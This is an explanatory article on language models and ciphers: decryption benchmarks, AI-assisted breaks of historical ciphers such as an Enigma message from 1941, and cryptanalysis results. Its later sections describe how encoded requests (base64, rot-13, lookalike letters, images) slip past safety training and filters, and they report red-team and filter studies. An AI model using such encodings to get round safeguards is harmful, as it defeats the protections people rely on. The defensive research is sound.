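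- On familiar text such as Shakespeare quotations, Claude scored 69%, compared with 49% on private records.

Text length affected Claude's score less than the earlier arithmetic on error rates would suggest. Claude scored 49% on records averaging 70 characters and 48% on records averaging 182. If its failures had come from independent errors, equally likely at each character, the second score would have been about 16%. Its score depended mainly on the cipher. o1's score fell from 48% to 34%, so it probably made more errors as the text grew.

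### Ciphertext without examples

*Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Mismatched-Generalization* (Maskey, Zhu and Naseem, 2025) also tested the harder case in which the model receives only a ciphertext. The earlier Morse and Caesar scores came from a version of this benchmark whose prompt included one solved example of each of the nine methods. The table gives exact-match scores on 501 texts per method, first without examples and then with them, for models released in 2024.

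| Method | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caesar, always shift 3 | 98% → 99% | 66% → 90% | 41% → 58% |
| Atbash | 92% → 90% | 12% → 17% | 18% → 28% |
| Vigenère | 1% → 3% | 1% → 3% | 0% → 3% |
| Rail fence | 0% → 1% | 0% → 1% | 0% → 0% |
| Playfair | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| "RSA" | 0% → 1% | 0% → 1% | 0% → 0% |
| AES | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

The high scores involve little searching, because Atbash has no key and a model can decode every Caesar text by trying the most famous shift first. Maskey and colleagues conclude that models decrypt only the methods that are common in their training text. The results are consistent with that, but Claude scored 92% on Atbash and GPT-4o scored 12%, which suggests that models with broadly similar training data can differ a lot.

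A large number of keys doesn't explain the failures either. A rail fence cipher writes the message in a zigzag across several rows and then reads off the rows, so "meet at noon" on three rows becomes "maoettonen". The key is the number of rows, so there are fewer possible keys than letters in the message. The models still decrypted almost none of these messages correctly. Decrypting them requires tracking the position of every letter, which also made reversal hard for models that read tokens.

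The row labelled RSA effectively tests simple substitution, not modern cryptography. RSA is a widely used public-key method that relies on the difficulty of factoring enormous numbers, but the benchmark used 3233, which is 53 × 61, and encrypted one character at a time, so each character always becomes the same number. The solved example in the prompt reveals the numbers for the space and 18 of the 26 lowercase letters. Another text in the data set begins 2159 2170 1313, and the example is enough to read this as "The". Yet the best models got only 1% of these texts right. They failed to notice a pattern visible in the prompt, possibly in part because the numbers took almost 14 times as many tokens as the plaintext. By contrast, models should be expected to score zero on AES, the standard modern cipher, when the key is a random 128-bit one.

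Identifying a method was easier than undoing it. GPT-4o's F1 score for naming the method was 0.43 without examples and 0.69 with them. Some methods, such as Morse with its dots and dashes, are easy to recognise, so a model can name the method without being able to decrypt the text.

Some decryptions were only partly correct. When GPT-4o mini decrypted a sentence of advice from a Caesar cipher, it rendered "patients with hypertension" as "patience with your expectations", but got the rest right, including the part about monitoring blood pressure. Gemini 1.5 Pro decoded a sentence about success as "uvwxyz is the sum of small efforts". It also rendered a statement about the discovery of CRISPR-Cas9 as one about "the construction of blue box9", but correctly decoded the part about it having revolutionized genetic engineering.

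In all three cases the model recovered the common phrases but lost the subject of the sentence. A reader would learn the general topic at best. Maskey and colleagues treat high similarity scores as a sign of comprehension, which is reasonable for the blood-pressure sentence but generous for "blue box9", which scored 0.70.

### Naming a modern algorithm

Ibrahim and Salama set a task that sounds easier in *ACTS A multi-tier benchmark evaluating LLM cipher identification under controlled blind conditions* (September 2026). The model only has to name the algorithm that produced a file. The seven algorithms were two versions of AES, the older DES and 3DES, the stream cipher ChaCha20, properly used RSA, and ML-KEM-768, a 2024 standard meant to withstand quantum computers.

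Designers of modern ciphers aim for output that nobody without the key can distinguish from random bytes, because any visible pattern could help an attacker. If they succeed, the bytes contain no usable trace of which cipher made them. Ibrahim and Salama compared the byte counts of ML-KEM and AES files 400 times and found a negligible difference. A model's failure to tell the two apart from their bytes isn't a sign of bad reasoning, because the bytes lack the information it would need.

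Files do have other clues, mainly their length. DES and 3DES work in blocks of 8 bytes and AES in blocks of 16, while ChaCha20 output can have any length. An ML-KEM-768 ciphertext is always 1,088 bytes, and a block of RSA with a 2,048-bit key is always 256 bytes. If message lengths were random, a solver using length alone could identify the cipher for about 62% of the files. It would get RSA, ML-KEM and most ChaCha20 files right, but would have to guess between the two versions of AES and between DES and 3DES.

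| What the solver had | Correct |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 14% |
| Ciphertext only, average of three models | 31% |
| Ciphertext and analysis tools, one AI agent | 41% |
| Ciphertext and a filename containing the answer, average of three models | 72% |
| Ciphertext, tools and filename, one AI agent | 93% |
| Features of the file, conventional trained classifier | 69% |

The classifier, a random forest, was trained on thousands of labelled files and tested on a larger set, so its score isn't directly comparable with the others. The score does confirm that the files contained clues. Nearly all of the classifier's accuracy came from structural features such as length, and adding 16 zero bytes to the front of a file changed its prediction 76% of the time.

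The three models (Gemma 4 31B, GPT-OSS 120B and Nemotron Super) made poor use of those clues. To use the length, a model has to count the bytes in a long string of meaningless characters, a kind of counting that o1-preview got wrong on 20 letters. Their 31% is therefore weak evidence about their knowledge of cryptography. It is also weak evidence about the leading models of 2026, which Ibrahim and Salama left out because of cost.

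The 72% is more surprising because the filename revealed the answer. Ibrahim and Salama think the mass of random characters distracted the models. Their limit of 512 tokens per reply may also have cut off some models before they answered.

Ibrahim and Salama also conclude that making a model write out its reasoning doesn't help with this task. But for most of that comparison, they replaced the models with a fixed rule based on file size. The rule gave much the same answers whichever style of reasoning it was supposed to represent, so the comparison can't show whether a real model would benefit.

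## Historical ciphers solved with AI in 2026

Most decryption tests so far confined the model to text. A modern codebreaker would also look up related messages and write a program to do the searching. In late summer and autumn 2026, engineers and hobbyists let models work that way on real messages that nobody had been able to read.

### An Enigma message from July 1941

On 10 July 1941, the quartermaster's radio station of the SS Totenkopf division received an 82-letter message enciphered on Enigma, the German forces' cipher machine. Researchers call the message MVUEH, after the five letters that identify it. Every attempt to break it since 2005 had failed, according to *The MVUEH Break* (Weierud, 2026). Frode Weierud runs Crypto Cellar Research, a website that publishes unbroken Enigma messages. In mid-September 2026, Carter Leffer asked GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's most powerful public model,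 whether it could break any of them. The model found the key to MVUEH within two days.

Pressing a key on Enigma sends a current through a plugboard, three wheels and a reflector, then back through the wheels and the plugboard to a lamp that shows the enciphered letter. At least one wheel turns before each letter, so the substitution keeps changing. The plugboard swaps letters in pairs and stays the same all day. Sender and receiver had to share these settings:

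| Setting | Possibilities |
|---|---|
| Three wheels out of five, in order | 60 |
| Ring position on each wheel | 26³ = 17,576 |
| Ten pairs of letters on the plugboard | about 151 trillion |
| All together | about 159 quintillion |

That is about 67 bits of key, so by Shannon's formula about 21 letters would be enough to identify the right key. MVUEH has almost four times as many, so it contained enough information, and the difficulty was searching for the key. Programs for breaking Enigma often start from a partly correct plugboard, score how closely the output resembles German, and keep changes that raise the score. Leffer's illustrated case study *MVUEH* (2026) explains that the message was too short for these scores to be reliable.

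GPT-6 Astra chose MVUEH from the unbroken messages on the site. According to the case study, MVUEH was attractive because there was a second copy of the text, a recorded header, and other messages from the period that had already been solved. One of those was SIPVX, the next message in the station's log, which Alex Shovkoplyas broke in 2017. The SIPVX key didn't decrypt MVUEH, but GPT-6 Astra suspected that the two plaintexts were related, and SIPVX contained a place name sent twice, ROSENOW ROSENOW.

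### Why a crib shrinks the search

A guessed piece of plaintext is called a crib. This one has 14 letters, so it could fit at 69 positions in an 82-letter message. Enigma never encrypts a letter as itself, which rules out any position where a letter of the crib lines up with the same letter in the ciphertext. On average, that leaves about 40 positions.

The larger saving is on the plugboard, which accounts for most of the 159 quintillion settings. Write *S* for the plugboard's swaps and *M*ᵢ for what the wheels and reflector do at the *i*-th letter. Then plaintext letter *p*ᵢ becomes ciphertext letter

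*c*ᵢ = *S*(*M*ᵢ(*S*(*p*ᵢ)))

Swapping twice changes nothing, so

*S*(*c*ᵢ) = *M*ᵢ(*S*(*p*ᵢ))

If the solver assumes a wheel setting and a plugboard partner for one crib letter, the second formula gives the partner of the ciphertext letter below it. Suppose an O in the crib sits above a K, and the solver assumes that the plugboard joins O to D. If the wheels turn D into T at that point, the plugboard must join K to T. The next O sits above another letter and gives another pairing. If the pairings give any letter two partners, the assumption is wrong. If all 26 assumptions about O fail, the solver can reject the wheel setting without listing any full plugboards.

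ROSENOWROSENOW suits this method because it contains only six different letters, and O occurs four times. A single assumption about O therefore has four consequences, any of which may lead to a contradiction.

Over a stretch this short, the main unknowns are the order of the wheels and their position, which give 60 × 17,576 ≈ 1.05 million combinations. An ordinary computer can test 26 assumptions for each combination at 40 places for the crib, which takes about a billion short checks, plus some extra ones for the points where the middle wheel might turn.

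The British machines that searched this way during the war were called Bombes. GPT-6 Astra tried several other approaches first, then wrote an Enigma simulator and its own Bombe in Python and C++, ran the ROSENOW crib through the Bombe, and found the key.

### Why it had taken so long

The key differed from the other two known from that day, even in its wheels. It used II, V and III, while the others used V, I and II.

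Weierud names two further obstacles. The first was that the published transcription of the ciphertext had several errors. A wrong letter normally spoils only one letter of an Enigma plaintext, because the wheels turn the same way whichever letter is typed. But if the wrong letter is in the part of the ciphertext matched to a crib (a guessed piece of plaintext), the right key produces a contradiction and the program rejects it. The second obstacle was the left-hand wheel, which turns only about once in 650 letters but turned at the 72nd letter of this message. A program that assumed it stayed still would have produced nonsense for the last 11 letters.

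In the decrypted message, the sender asks for a route of march, gives their location as Rosenow, and requests an immediate reply by radio. The text is the same as SIPVX apart from a missing letter in "Bitte" (please) and a signature that SIPVX repeats.

Even among settings that agree with the message's header, about four wrong ones would fit the 14-letter crib by chance at each position where it could stand. The other 68 letters rule them out, because only the right key also turns those letters into German. The recovered key is also consistent with the header. The sender set the wheels to GTA, enciphered the message's starting position and transmitted the result, KCI. The recovered key turns KCI back into RWD, and the message decodes from RWD. The solver had to choose a reading where the two surviving copies differed, which leaves some room to make a key fit, but a few doubtful letters can't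 account for a whole message.

Weierud, who confirmed the solution, writes that GPT-6 Astra found it entirely on its own. He says Leffer chose neither the message nor the method, though Weierud has seen only some of the logs. The model still relied on human work, especially the transcriptions on the website and the 2017 solution of SIPVX.

In August 2025, a hobbyist in the discussion thread *Midnight Enigma dev page* (2025) reported with relief that ChatGPT couldn't decode an Enigma message. It lost track when picking out one day's settings from a scanned key sheet, and even when he supplied the settings, it needed help with the procedure. He was trying out a chatbot, whereas Leffer's model worked for two days with programming tools, so the difference in results is only partly due to the model.

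A second Enigma message was broken five days after MVUEH. In a comment under Schneier's *GPT-6 Astra Breaks an Old Enigma Message* (2026), Weierud reported that the person who broke it had help from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The message has 63 letters and dates from 31 July 1941. The crib was XHARTJENSTEINX, a signature that occurs very often in these messages, between the X's that operators used as separators. It covers 14 of the 63 letters, which leaves 49 to test the key.

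### A radio message from 1918 and a letter from 1809

The German army used the ADFGVX cipher in the First World War. The sender first replaces each letter or digit with a pair of symbols that give its row and column in a six-by-six grid, labelled A, D, F, G, V and X along both sides. The sender then writes these symbols in rows under a keyword and reads them off by column, in the alphabetical order of the keyword's letters. This separates the two halves of most pairs, so counting how often each symbol appears no longer helps much.

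prinz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra Solves a WWI German Radio Cipher*, describes how the model read a message of 170 symbols sent on 27 November 1918. The keyword was TRUPPENVERSCHIEBUNG (troop movement), which has 19 letters, so the symbols fill eight full rows and one row of 18. T comes 16th in alphabetical order, and the 15 columns before it hold 134 symbols. The first symbol of the plaintext is therefore the 135th of the message, an A. The second is the 108th, a V. The grid starts with the same keyword without its repeated letters (T, R, U, P, E), so AV, the fifth letter of the first row, is E.

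The decoded text reports that an English cruiser had reached Sevastopol and that an Allied squadron would follow on the 26th. GPT-6 Astra then looked for naval records. The log of HMS Canterbury records the cruiser's arrival on 24 November and the squadron's on 26 November. The decoded text gives the cruiser's date as a garbled "S4", which can be read as the 24th only with the help of the log. The squadron's date was readable without the log and matches it.

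A book on German military ciphers had already published the keyword, dating its use from 9 December. A possible explanation from GPT-6 Astra is that earlier solvers missed it because the message was sent 12 days before that date. If so, finding the key required hardly any search beyond trying the published keyword on an earlier message.

In 1809, Napoleon's stepson Eugène, the viceroy of Italy, wrote to Marshal Marmont, who was stationed across the Adriatic. About two dozen lines of the letter were in symbols, numbers and letters. Live Science's *'A kind of Rosetta Stone'* reports that the engineer Carter Church gave GPT-6 Astra one prompt and one image and had a solution six hours later. The image was a blurry reproduction from a 1969 French Army journal, according to The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026), so the model had to transcribe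 the signs as well as break the code.

Church told Live Science that such a solution is "mechanically testable", because a wrong key would almost never give coherent text that also fits the history. This argument is convincing for signs that recur, since each has to make sense everywhere it appears, but weaker for a sign that occurs only once, because a solver can read it as whatever fits the sentence.

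The 217 years are a poor measure of the cipher's difficulty. Church said that historians often leave such ciphers alone because they have more important problems, and this one had been in an online archive.

### Checking a solution

A proposed solution has to explain more information than the solver supplied through the key, the choices between doubtful readings and any exceptions to the rule. Each letter of sensible English in the resulting text provides about 3.2 bits of evidence. If the exceptions add up to about as many bits as the text provides, a solver could have produced a different message just as easily.

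*Logopandecteision*, a book from the 1650s by the royalist Thomas Urquhart, contains 32 petitions and, in at least one edition, an English cipher of two lines with 32 numbers each. *Claude Fable 5.1 Solves the Cyphral Distich* (Jaff, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model found the rule in 44 minutes. The first number in a line refers to the first petition, the second number to the second petition, and so on. Each number gives the position of a word in its petition, and the first letters of these words spell the message. The first line reads "O God uphold King Charls the Second and", and the second continues "make him the supreme ruler of this land".

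Jaff calls the result self-verifying, with good reason. Each line uses exactly 32 letters, the lines rhyme, and the rule has no adjustable parameters. Even if the model had tried a million rules, it would have had only about 20 bits of freedom, compared with about 205 bits of evidence from 64 letters of English.

Readers still raised doubts in the comments on Schneier's *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher* (2026). One linked to findings filed as a refutation. Another quoted an unsourced claim on Wikipedia that the original 1653 book in the British Library has no cipher after the 32nd petition. Jaff's text apparently came from an 1834 reprint. A third reader suspected that pirated early copies might contain additions.

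If the 1653 printing really lacks the cipher, Urquhart may not have written it, and the argument that a royalist would hide such a prayer loses its force. That wouldn't affect the decryption. To disprove the decryption, a critic would have to count to the 64 words and show that they don't begin with these letters. Anyone with the reprint can check this in an afternoon.

Claude Fable 5.1 also produced a solution to a longer cipher by Urquhart, with 285 numbers, but this solution needs more allowances. Each number counts words on a page of another of his books, *The Jewel*. The model matched 231 of 275 readable positions exactly, and the other 44 are off by one to three words. From the 159th number on, the solution works only if the page count is reduced by one, and nine letters in the fifth line make no sense. Allowing an error of three words either way gives seven words to choose from, so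 a match at those 44 positions is much weaker evidence. The 231 exact matches are still far too many to be chance, and the model listed the exceptions. But the poem's overall sense is more reliable than any single word in it.

These cases are also a favourable sample. Jaff told the model to avoid ciphers that could have many plausible answers and steered it away from the most famous unsolved ones, such as the fourth part of the Kryptos sculpture at the CIA's headquarters. He had spent months trying other models on unsolved ciphers without getting a verified solution.

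### Postcards and the ciphers that remain

Around 1900, people often wrote postcards in simple substitution ciphers so that the postman and their family couldn't read them. *Solving Historical Ciphers with AI*, a case study for the 2026 HistoCrypt conference, tested GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 on a collection of these postcards. It split the work into two stages, first transcribing and interpreting the picture, then deciphering the transcribed text. It concluded that GPT-5.2 could already do most of the required tasks with acceptable quality, even for researchers with no special training in using AI.

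The study worked through selected typical cards, so it doesn't give a success rate. Some cards will be too short for any solver, since a greeting may have fewer than the roughly 28 letters needed to solve a simple substitution cipher.

Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer who keeps an online list of unsolved historical ciphers, checked the Marmont solution for Church. The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’* (2026) reports that in October 2026 he said AI had solved most of the ciphers on his list since mid-September. Some people had used GPT-6 Astra and others had used Anthropic's models. A fellow codebreaker had told him, "I feel useless." Tomokiyo called 2026 a turning point, but said he had mixed feelings because the models seemed to solve such hard problems so easily.

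Tomokiyo expects some of the remaining ciphers to stay unsolved for years because there is too little relevant data. The solved cases suggest that this often means a lack of related material, though it could also mean a short ciphertext. Solvers had a solved near-duplicate of MVUEH, a published keyword for the 1918 message, and the book in which Urquhart's numbers were printed. Without related messages, known keys or context, a message of the same length might have stayed unsolved.

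In *AI labs need to start funding historical research*, the historian Benjamin Breen (2026) similarly argues that current models do best on historical problems that experts have already identified, that have fully digitized data, that custom code can help solve, and whose answers people can clearly prove or disprove. Unsolved ciphers on a public website meet all four conditions, so they are a poor guide to how well models would do at historical research in general.

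### The model plans and the program handles the letters

Enigma is very poorly suited to a model working in text. The machine puts each letter through nine substitutions, so decoding 82 letters with a single key takes 738 substitutions. At 99.9% accuracy per substitution, a model would make at least one mistake about half the time. The search for the right key needed something like a billion short checks, so a model could not have done it through written reasoning.

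Tokenization matters very little when a program processes the ciphertext, because the program stores it as separate characters. The program also isn't biased toward likely text unless its scoring rewards it. The small copying errors that kept reasoning models from transcribing a whole Morse passage don't build up either, if the ciphertext reaches the program intact. Loading it directly from a web page is safer than having the model retype it.

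Specialists already knew these methods. In 2023 George Lasry and two colleagues used their own programs to help read more than 50 enciphered letters by Mary, Queen of Scots. The difference in 2026 was that the model could choose the target, write the program, interpret its failures and decide what to try next. Church said he had needed to learn very little about codebreaking or the period, and that AI mostly contributes persistence.

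The model can still make letter-level mistakes when it transcribes a cipher. In the Marmont letter and the postcards, it had to recognise handwritten or badly printed signs before any program could work on them. This step depends on how well the model reads images and has little to do with text tokenization. If the model reads two signs as one, or one sign as two, even a perfect solver will produce errors. Checking the plaintext sign by sign against the picture catches many of these mistakes, because a wrong transcription usually leaves a misspelled word.

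For these cases, nobody published an attempt by the same model on the same message without tools. Enigma doesn't need that controlled comparison, because it takes too much computation to solve without tools. The comparison would be interesting for Urquhart's couplet, because the hard part was noticing the two 32s, and a careful model could count the 64 words in writing.

### Modern cryptography

Modern ciphers remove most of the clues that these solutions relied on, and even a guessed phrase doesn't help much against AES. Researchers therefore look for a mathematical flaw in a cipher's design that would let them avoid searching through all the keys.

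*CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, July 2026) measures how well models attack cryptographic algorithms. Its 191 tasks come mostly from four competitions in which the US standards institute NIST chose new algorithms, and they include block ciphers, hash functions and digital signatures. The model gets an algorithm's source code and has to write an attack script, which runs against a program that holds the secret key and answers only permitted queries. The benchmark then reruns the script with fresh random values to make sure that a success wasn't luck.

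Forty-nine of the tasks have a known practical attack. Of the five models tested, GLM-5.2, an open model, broke the fewest of these tasks (32) and Claude Mythos 5 broke the most (42). Some of the known attacks had been published, so the researchers read each model's work to check whether it had recalled the attack or rediscovered it. In many cases, the models had found a different weakness or a variant of the known attack. When they failed, they had usually identified the right kind of attack but ran out of budget before turning it into working code.

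The other 142 tasks have no known practical attack, and each model broke 6 to 12 of them at full strength. In the most striking case, two models independently found an attack on SpoC, a scheme that both encrypts messages and detects tampering. The attack recovers the full 128-bit key after only two queries, whereas trying every key would be infeasible. Other successes exploited gaps in a scheme's specification, so they are weaker evidence about the strength of the underlying idea. Each model also broke 24 to 61 deliberately weakened versions, but an AI model had helped to design many of these, and the weakening sometimes introduced accidental bugs that made the attack easier.

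Automatic checking works only for attacks fast enough to run. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview improved the best attack on AES reduced from 10 rounds to 7, but the attack is far too slow to run, so two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. The model found the improvement in about a week. It had at first written that there was nothing easy to find, and it kept looking only because a researcher told it to.

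Mythos Preview also worked with one researcher on HAWK, a candidate standard for digital signatures meant to resist forgery by quantum computers. In about 60 hours, and for roughly $100,000, it found an attack that halves the effective key size. For the small version, HAWK-256, the attack reduced the expected computation needed to recover a key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸.

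## Encoded requests and safety training

A model that can read ciphers can also read encoded requests. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with weapons, and many add filters that screen users' messages and the model's replies. Both protections can be weaker on encoded text than on plain English.

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) attributed this weakness to what it called mismatched generalization. A model learns general skills in pretraining from an enormous and varied body of text, then learns to refuse in safety training from a much narrower set of examples. Its skills can therefore extend to kinds of input that the safety examples never covered. For example, a model may have learned base64 from the web but been trained to refuse only in ordinary language, so it may answer a question in base64 that it would refuse in English.

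GPT-3.5 Turbo couldn't follow instructions in base64, which protected it from harmful requests encoded that way. GPT-4 could follow them, but with fewer safeguards than in English. Wei and colleagues couldn't inspect how either model was trained, so their evidence for the cause of this difference is indirect. Encoded requests also tend to come with instructions for handling the code, and those instructions can affect whether the model refuses.

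### How exposure changes with skill

A harmful request in code is useful to its sender only if the model reads it, doesn't refuse it and gives a good answer. As a rough formula,

exposure = *r* · (1 − *j*) · *q*

*r* is the chance that the model reads the request correctly, *j* is the chance that it then applies its usual judgement and refuses, and *q* is the quality of its answer compared with an answer in plain English. The numbers in this table are invented to show how the three combine.

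| Stage | *r* | *j* | *q* | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model can't read the code | 0.05 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.03 |
| It reads the code but doesn't treat the message as an ordinary request | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.50 |
| It reads the code and applies its usual judgement | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.02 |

Exposure rises with skill at first, and falls later only if judgement catches up. Wei and colleagues argue that making models larger doesn't ensure this, because a larger model also learns to read more codes. In 2023 they guessed that a successor to GPT-4 might follow instructions in rot-13. By August 2026 the best models could decode short words in ciphers they had probably never seen, so for many codes *r* is now close to 1 and exposure depends almost entirely on *j*, which decoding tests don't measure.

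The first stage is a matter of degree, since a model can pick up the topic of an encrypted text while missing its details, as Maskey and colleagues found. Disguise can also lower the quality of the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic paper on filters, tested Claude Opus 4 on multiple-choice science questions under two methods that people had used to disguise requests and replies. The model's accuracy fell from 74% to 49% under one method and to 32% under the other, where guessing would give about 25%. The gap between the two methods suggests that this loss of ability isn't a dependable safeguard.

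Written reasoning may move some models into the third stage. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company taught o1 the text of its safety rules and trained it to reason about them before answering. In the published example, o1 receives a request in rot-13, decodes it in its reasoning, identifies the attempt to trick it, consults the rules and refuses. Once the plaintext appears in the model's reasoning, training on ordinary text can apply to it.

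If that explanation is right, a model should be more vulnerable to encoded requests when it decodes them without writing anything down than when it reasons in writing. The best models of 2025 could already decode a good deal of base64 without written reasoning. Comparing one model's refusals under the two conditions would test the explanation. The o1 transcript is a single example that OpenAI selected, so it shows that a model can work this way but not how reliably it does.

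### Telling the stages apart

A tester can't identify the stage from the refusal rate on harmful coded requests alone, because a model might refuse everything that looks like code. The tester also needs to try harmless requests in the same code.

| What the model does | Harmless request in code | Harmful request in code |
|---|---|---|
| Can't read it | Confused or wrong answer | Confused or wrong answer |
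| Reads it without judging it | Answers | Answers |
| Reads it and judges it | Answers | Refuses |
| Refuses the format | Refuses | Refuses |

A model in the last row may or may not be able to read the code.

In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran both halves of this test on four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They used 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching topics, first in plain English and then with the letters replaced by lookalikes from other alphabets. All four models could read the altered text. The researchers call the difference between the two refusal rates the harm gap.

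| Model | Plain: harmful / harmless refused | Harm gap | Lookalikes: harmful / harmless refused | Harm gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% / 10% | 82 | 99% / 99% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92% / 11% | 81 | 91% / 30% | 61 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95% / 16% | 79 | 93% / 48% | 45 |
| Mistral 7B | 38% / 1% | 37 | 91% / 63% | 28 |

A test with only harmful requests would rank Llama as the safest of the four models on disguised text, although Llama no longer distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. Mistral would even seem to become safer when requests were encoded, since it refused 91% of harmful requests in that form and only 38% in plain English.

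For Llama, most of the change came from the wording around the message. When the researchers told Llama that the message was in code but left the request in plain English, it refused 83% of the harmless requests. The same announcement made almost no difference to Qwen, whose gap in refusal rates between harmful and harmless requests shrank only when the characters changed. Mistral refused every request, harmful or harmless, in another alphabet that it couldn't read, so even a perfect refusal rate is compatible with the first stage.

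The test also gives direct evidence of how far safety training carries over to disguised text. Tülu's developers released the model at several points in its training. Between the first and last releases, its harm gap rose by 25 points in plain English and by 26 points on the lookalike text. The training therefore improved the model's handling of disguised text, but the harm gap there was still about 34 points smaller than in plain English. Nearly all of the improvement came from refusing fewer harmless requests. The refusal rate for these fell from 45% to 16% in plain English and from 79% to 48% in disguise. The models tested were small, and the researchers make no claim about the leading ones.

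### Recognising harm and refusing it

Researchers can also test whether a model judges the content of an encoded text by asking it only to decrypt the text. *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (2025) found that a Claude model, averaged over several easy ciphers, exactly decrypted 71% of harmless texts but only 46% of harmful instructions. The paper treats the drop as a sign of refusal. If that is right, the model must have read enough of the harmful texts to tell that they were harmful.

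The edit similarity scores support this for one cipher but not for another. On the first, exact match fell from 99% to 64% and similarity fell from 1.00 to 0.70. By the same calculation as for the Morse scores, the failed answers had an average similarity of about 0.17, which is what unrelated text would score, so most of them were probably refusals. On the second, exact match fell by a similar amount, from 90% to 58%, but the failed answers averaged about 0.81, so they look like decryptions with mistakes. The harmful texts may have contained less predictable words, so a lower decryption score alone is weak evidence of judgement.

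A model can also carry information that a request is harmful and still comply. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) studied three coding models after training on harmful examples had weakened their refusals. Probes were trained on the models' hidden states to separate 300 harmful requests from 300 harmless ones. In the late layers, the probes still ranked a random harmful request above a random harmless one more than 97% of the time, even though the models complied with most of the harmful ones. The requests were not encoded, and the models had been deliberately damaged, but the result shows that recognizing harm doesn't guarantee refusal. Better decoding could therefore give a model all the information it needs to refuse, and the model might still comply.

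### Filters that read less than the model

A filter is usually a smaller and cheaper model than the one it protects, which creates a second mismatch. Wei and colleagues argued that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model, since a filter that can't decode base64 can't flag a request or reply written in it.

The same gap can occur without a cipher. In *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), two text-only filters blocked 100 and 81 of 100 harmful requests sent as text. When the same requests were sent as images, neither filter blocked any, because neither received the words. A filter that could also read images blocked 99 of 100 in both formats.

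A filter may miss a coded request because it fails to decode it, or because it decodes the request but doesn't block it. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unread or Unenforced?* that a better decoder can help only with the first failure, and more training on which requests to block can help only with the second.

They looked for the difference inside two open filters, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, with a probe trained on plain text. A standard significance test suggested that Llama Guard 3 could read 17 of the 19 encodings tried and WildGuard 12. After controls for text length, codes the underlying models couldn't read and prompts the probe had already seen, only 3 were left for Llama Guard 3 and 4 for WildGuard. In the most dramatic early result, the probe seemed to detect 77 of 100 harmful requests written in a shift cipher, while the filter blocked none. The underlying model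 couldn't decode that cipher, so the probe had presumably picked up something superficial.

A smaller effect remained. In text broken up by invisible characters, each filter held recoverable information about the harm in at least 7 or 8 of 100 harmful requests that it passed as safe. On genuine ciphers, neither filter blocked more than 2 requests in 100, and the probe couldn't establish whether the filters had read anything. That is a poor result for a filter protecting a leading model, but it matters less if the main model is as small as the filter, since that model probably can't read the ciphers either.

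Larger judges do much better than small filters. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026) tested small filters alongside large models and a dedicated judging system called Jev, which let through no more than 10% of harmful requests in any of four encodings. The difference also appeared on plain text. GPT-6 Astra caught 95% of attempts to plant instructions in material that a model reads, with no false alarms in 100 harmless cases, while Llama Guard 3 caught 30% with 9% false alarms.

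### Decoding before screening

When a safety filter can't read an encoded message, the most direct remedy is to decode the message with an ordinary program and screen the result. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) describes a small, fast filter that caught 7 of 100 harmful requests in base64, and all 100 when a decoding step was added before it. *Baszta* (2026), a paper on a Polish safety classifier, used the same approach for lookalike letters, converting them back to ordinary ones. The lookalikes changed 5.5% of the classifier's decisions without this step and none with it.

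Decoding causes few problems for legitimate users because a harmless message usually still looks harmless afterward. But the program has to distinguish encoded text from ordinary text. The word "meet", for example, is valid base64 and decodes to three unprintable bytes. Baszta's program does not decode web addresses, emails or numbers, since turning digits back into letters would corrupt them.

*Baszta* acknowledges that the step's designers tested it on disguises they could generate themselves, so the result doesn't extend to someone who adapts to the step. A program can quickly try all 25 Caesar shifts, but it can't list every code two parties might make up during a conversation.

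### Screening the answer

A filter that checks the model's reply doesn't need to decode the request if the reply is in plain language. This is useful when the model can decode requests better than the filter can. The filter fails when the reply is also encoded or uses ordinary words in place of sensitive ones, because such a reply can look harmless on its own.

Cunningham and colleagues responded by having one filter read the reply together with the request that prompted it. They paid people to look for ways past it, and counted an attack as high-risk if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. Testers found 2 such attacks in 226,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 against the older design, which screened requests and replies separately. At the older rate they would have found about four, so the difference could easily be chance. The case for the new design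 rests more on its logic and on how long testers took to get all eight questions answered. The one attack that did this took 100 hours to find, compared with an average of 27 hours for four such attacks on the older design.

Reading whole exchanges increased the computation needed for filtering by about half. A later version cut it to a fortieth, partly by using a probe on the main model's hidden states to decide which exchanges to check more closely. Such a probe may also narrow the gap in reading ability, since it uses the main model's processing of the message. It still has to learn which patterns indicate harm, and the false leads in *Unread or Unenforced?* show how easily a probe can learn the wrong ones. In 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a single method that got answers to all eight questions as detailed as an unprotected model's. Expert testers outside the paid programme had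 used automated tools to find such methods for an intermediate version.

Output screening can let a harmless answer to an odd-looking question reach the user, but a false alarm may stop a reply partway.

Safety training can also focus on the answer. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) argues that training a model to refuse based on the intent behind a request makes its behaviour brittle. The paper's method instead rewards the model for being as helpful as possible within limits on what it may output. The paper reports comparable safety on openly malicious requests and more helpful answers overall. A rule about the output should depend less on the language or code of the request, but this is an inference from the method that the results don't establish.

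### Training on coded text

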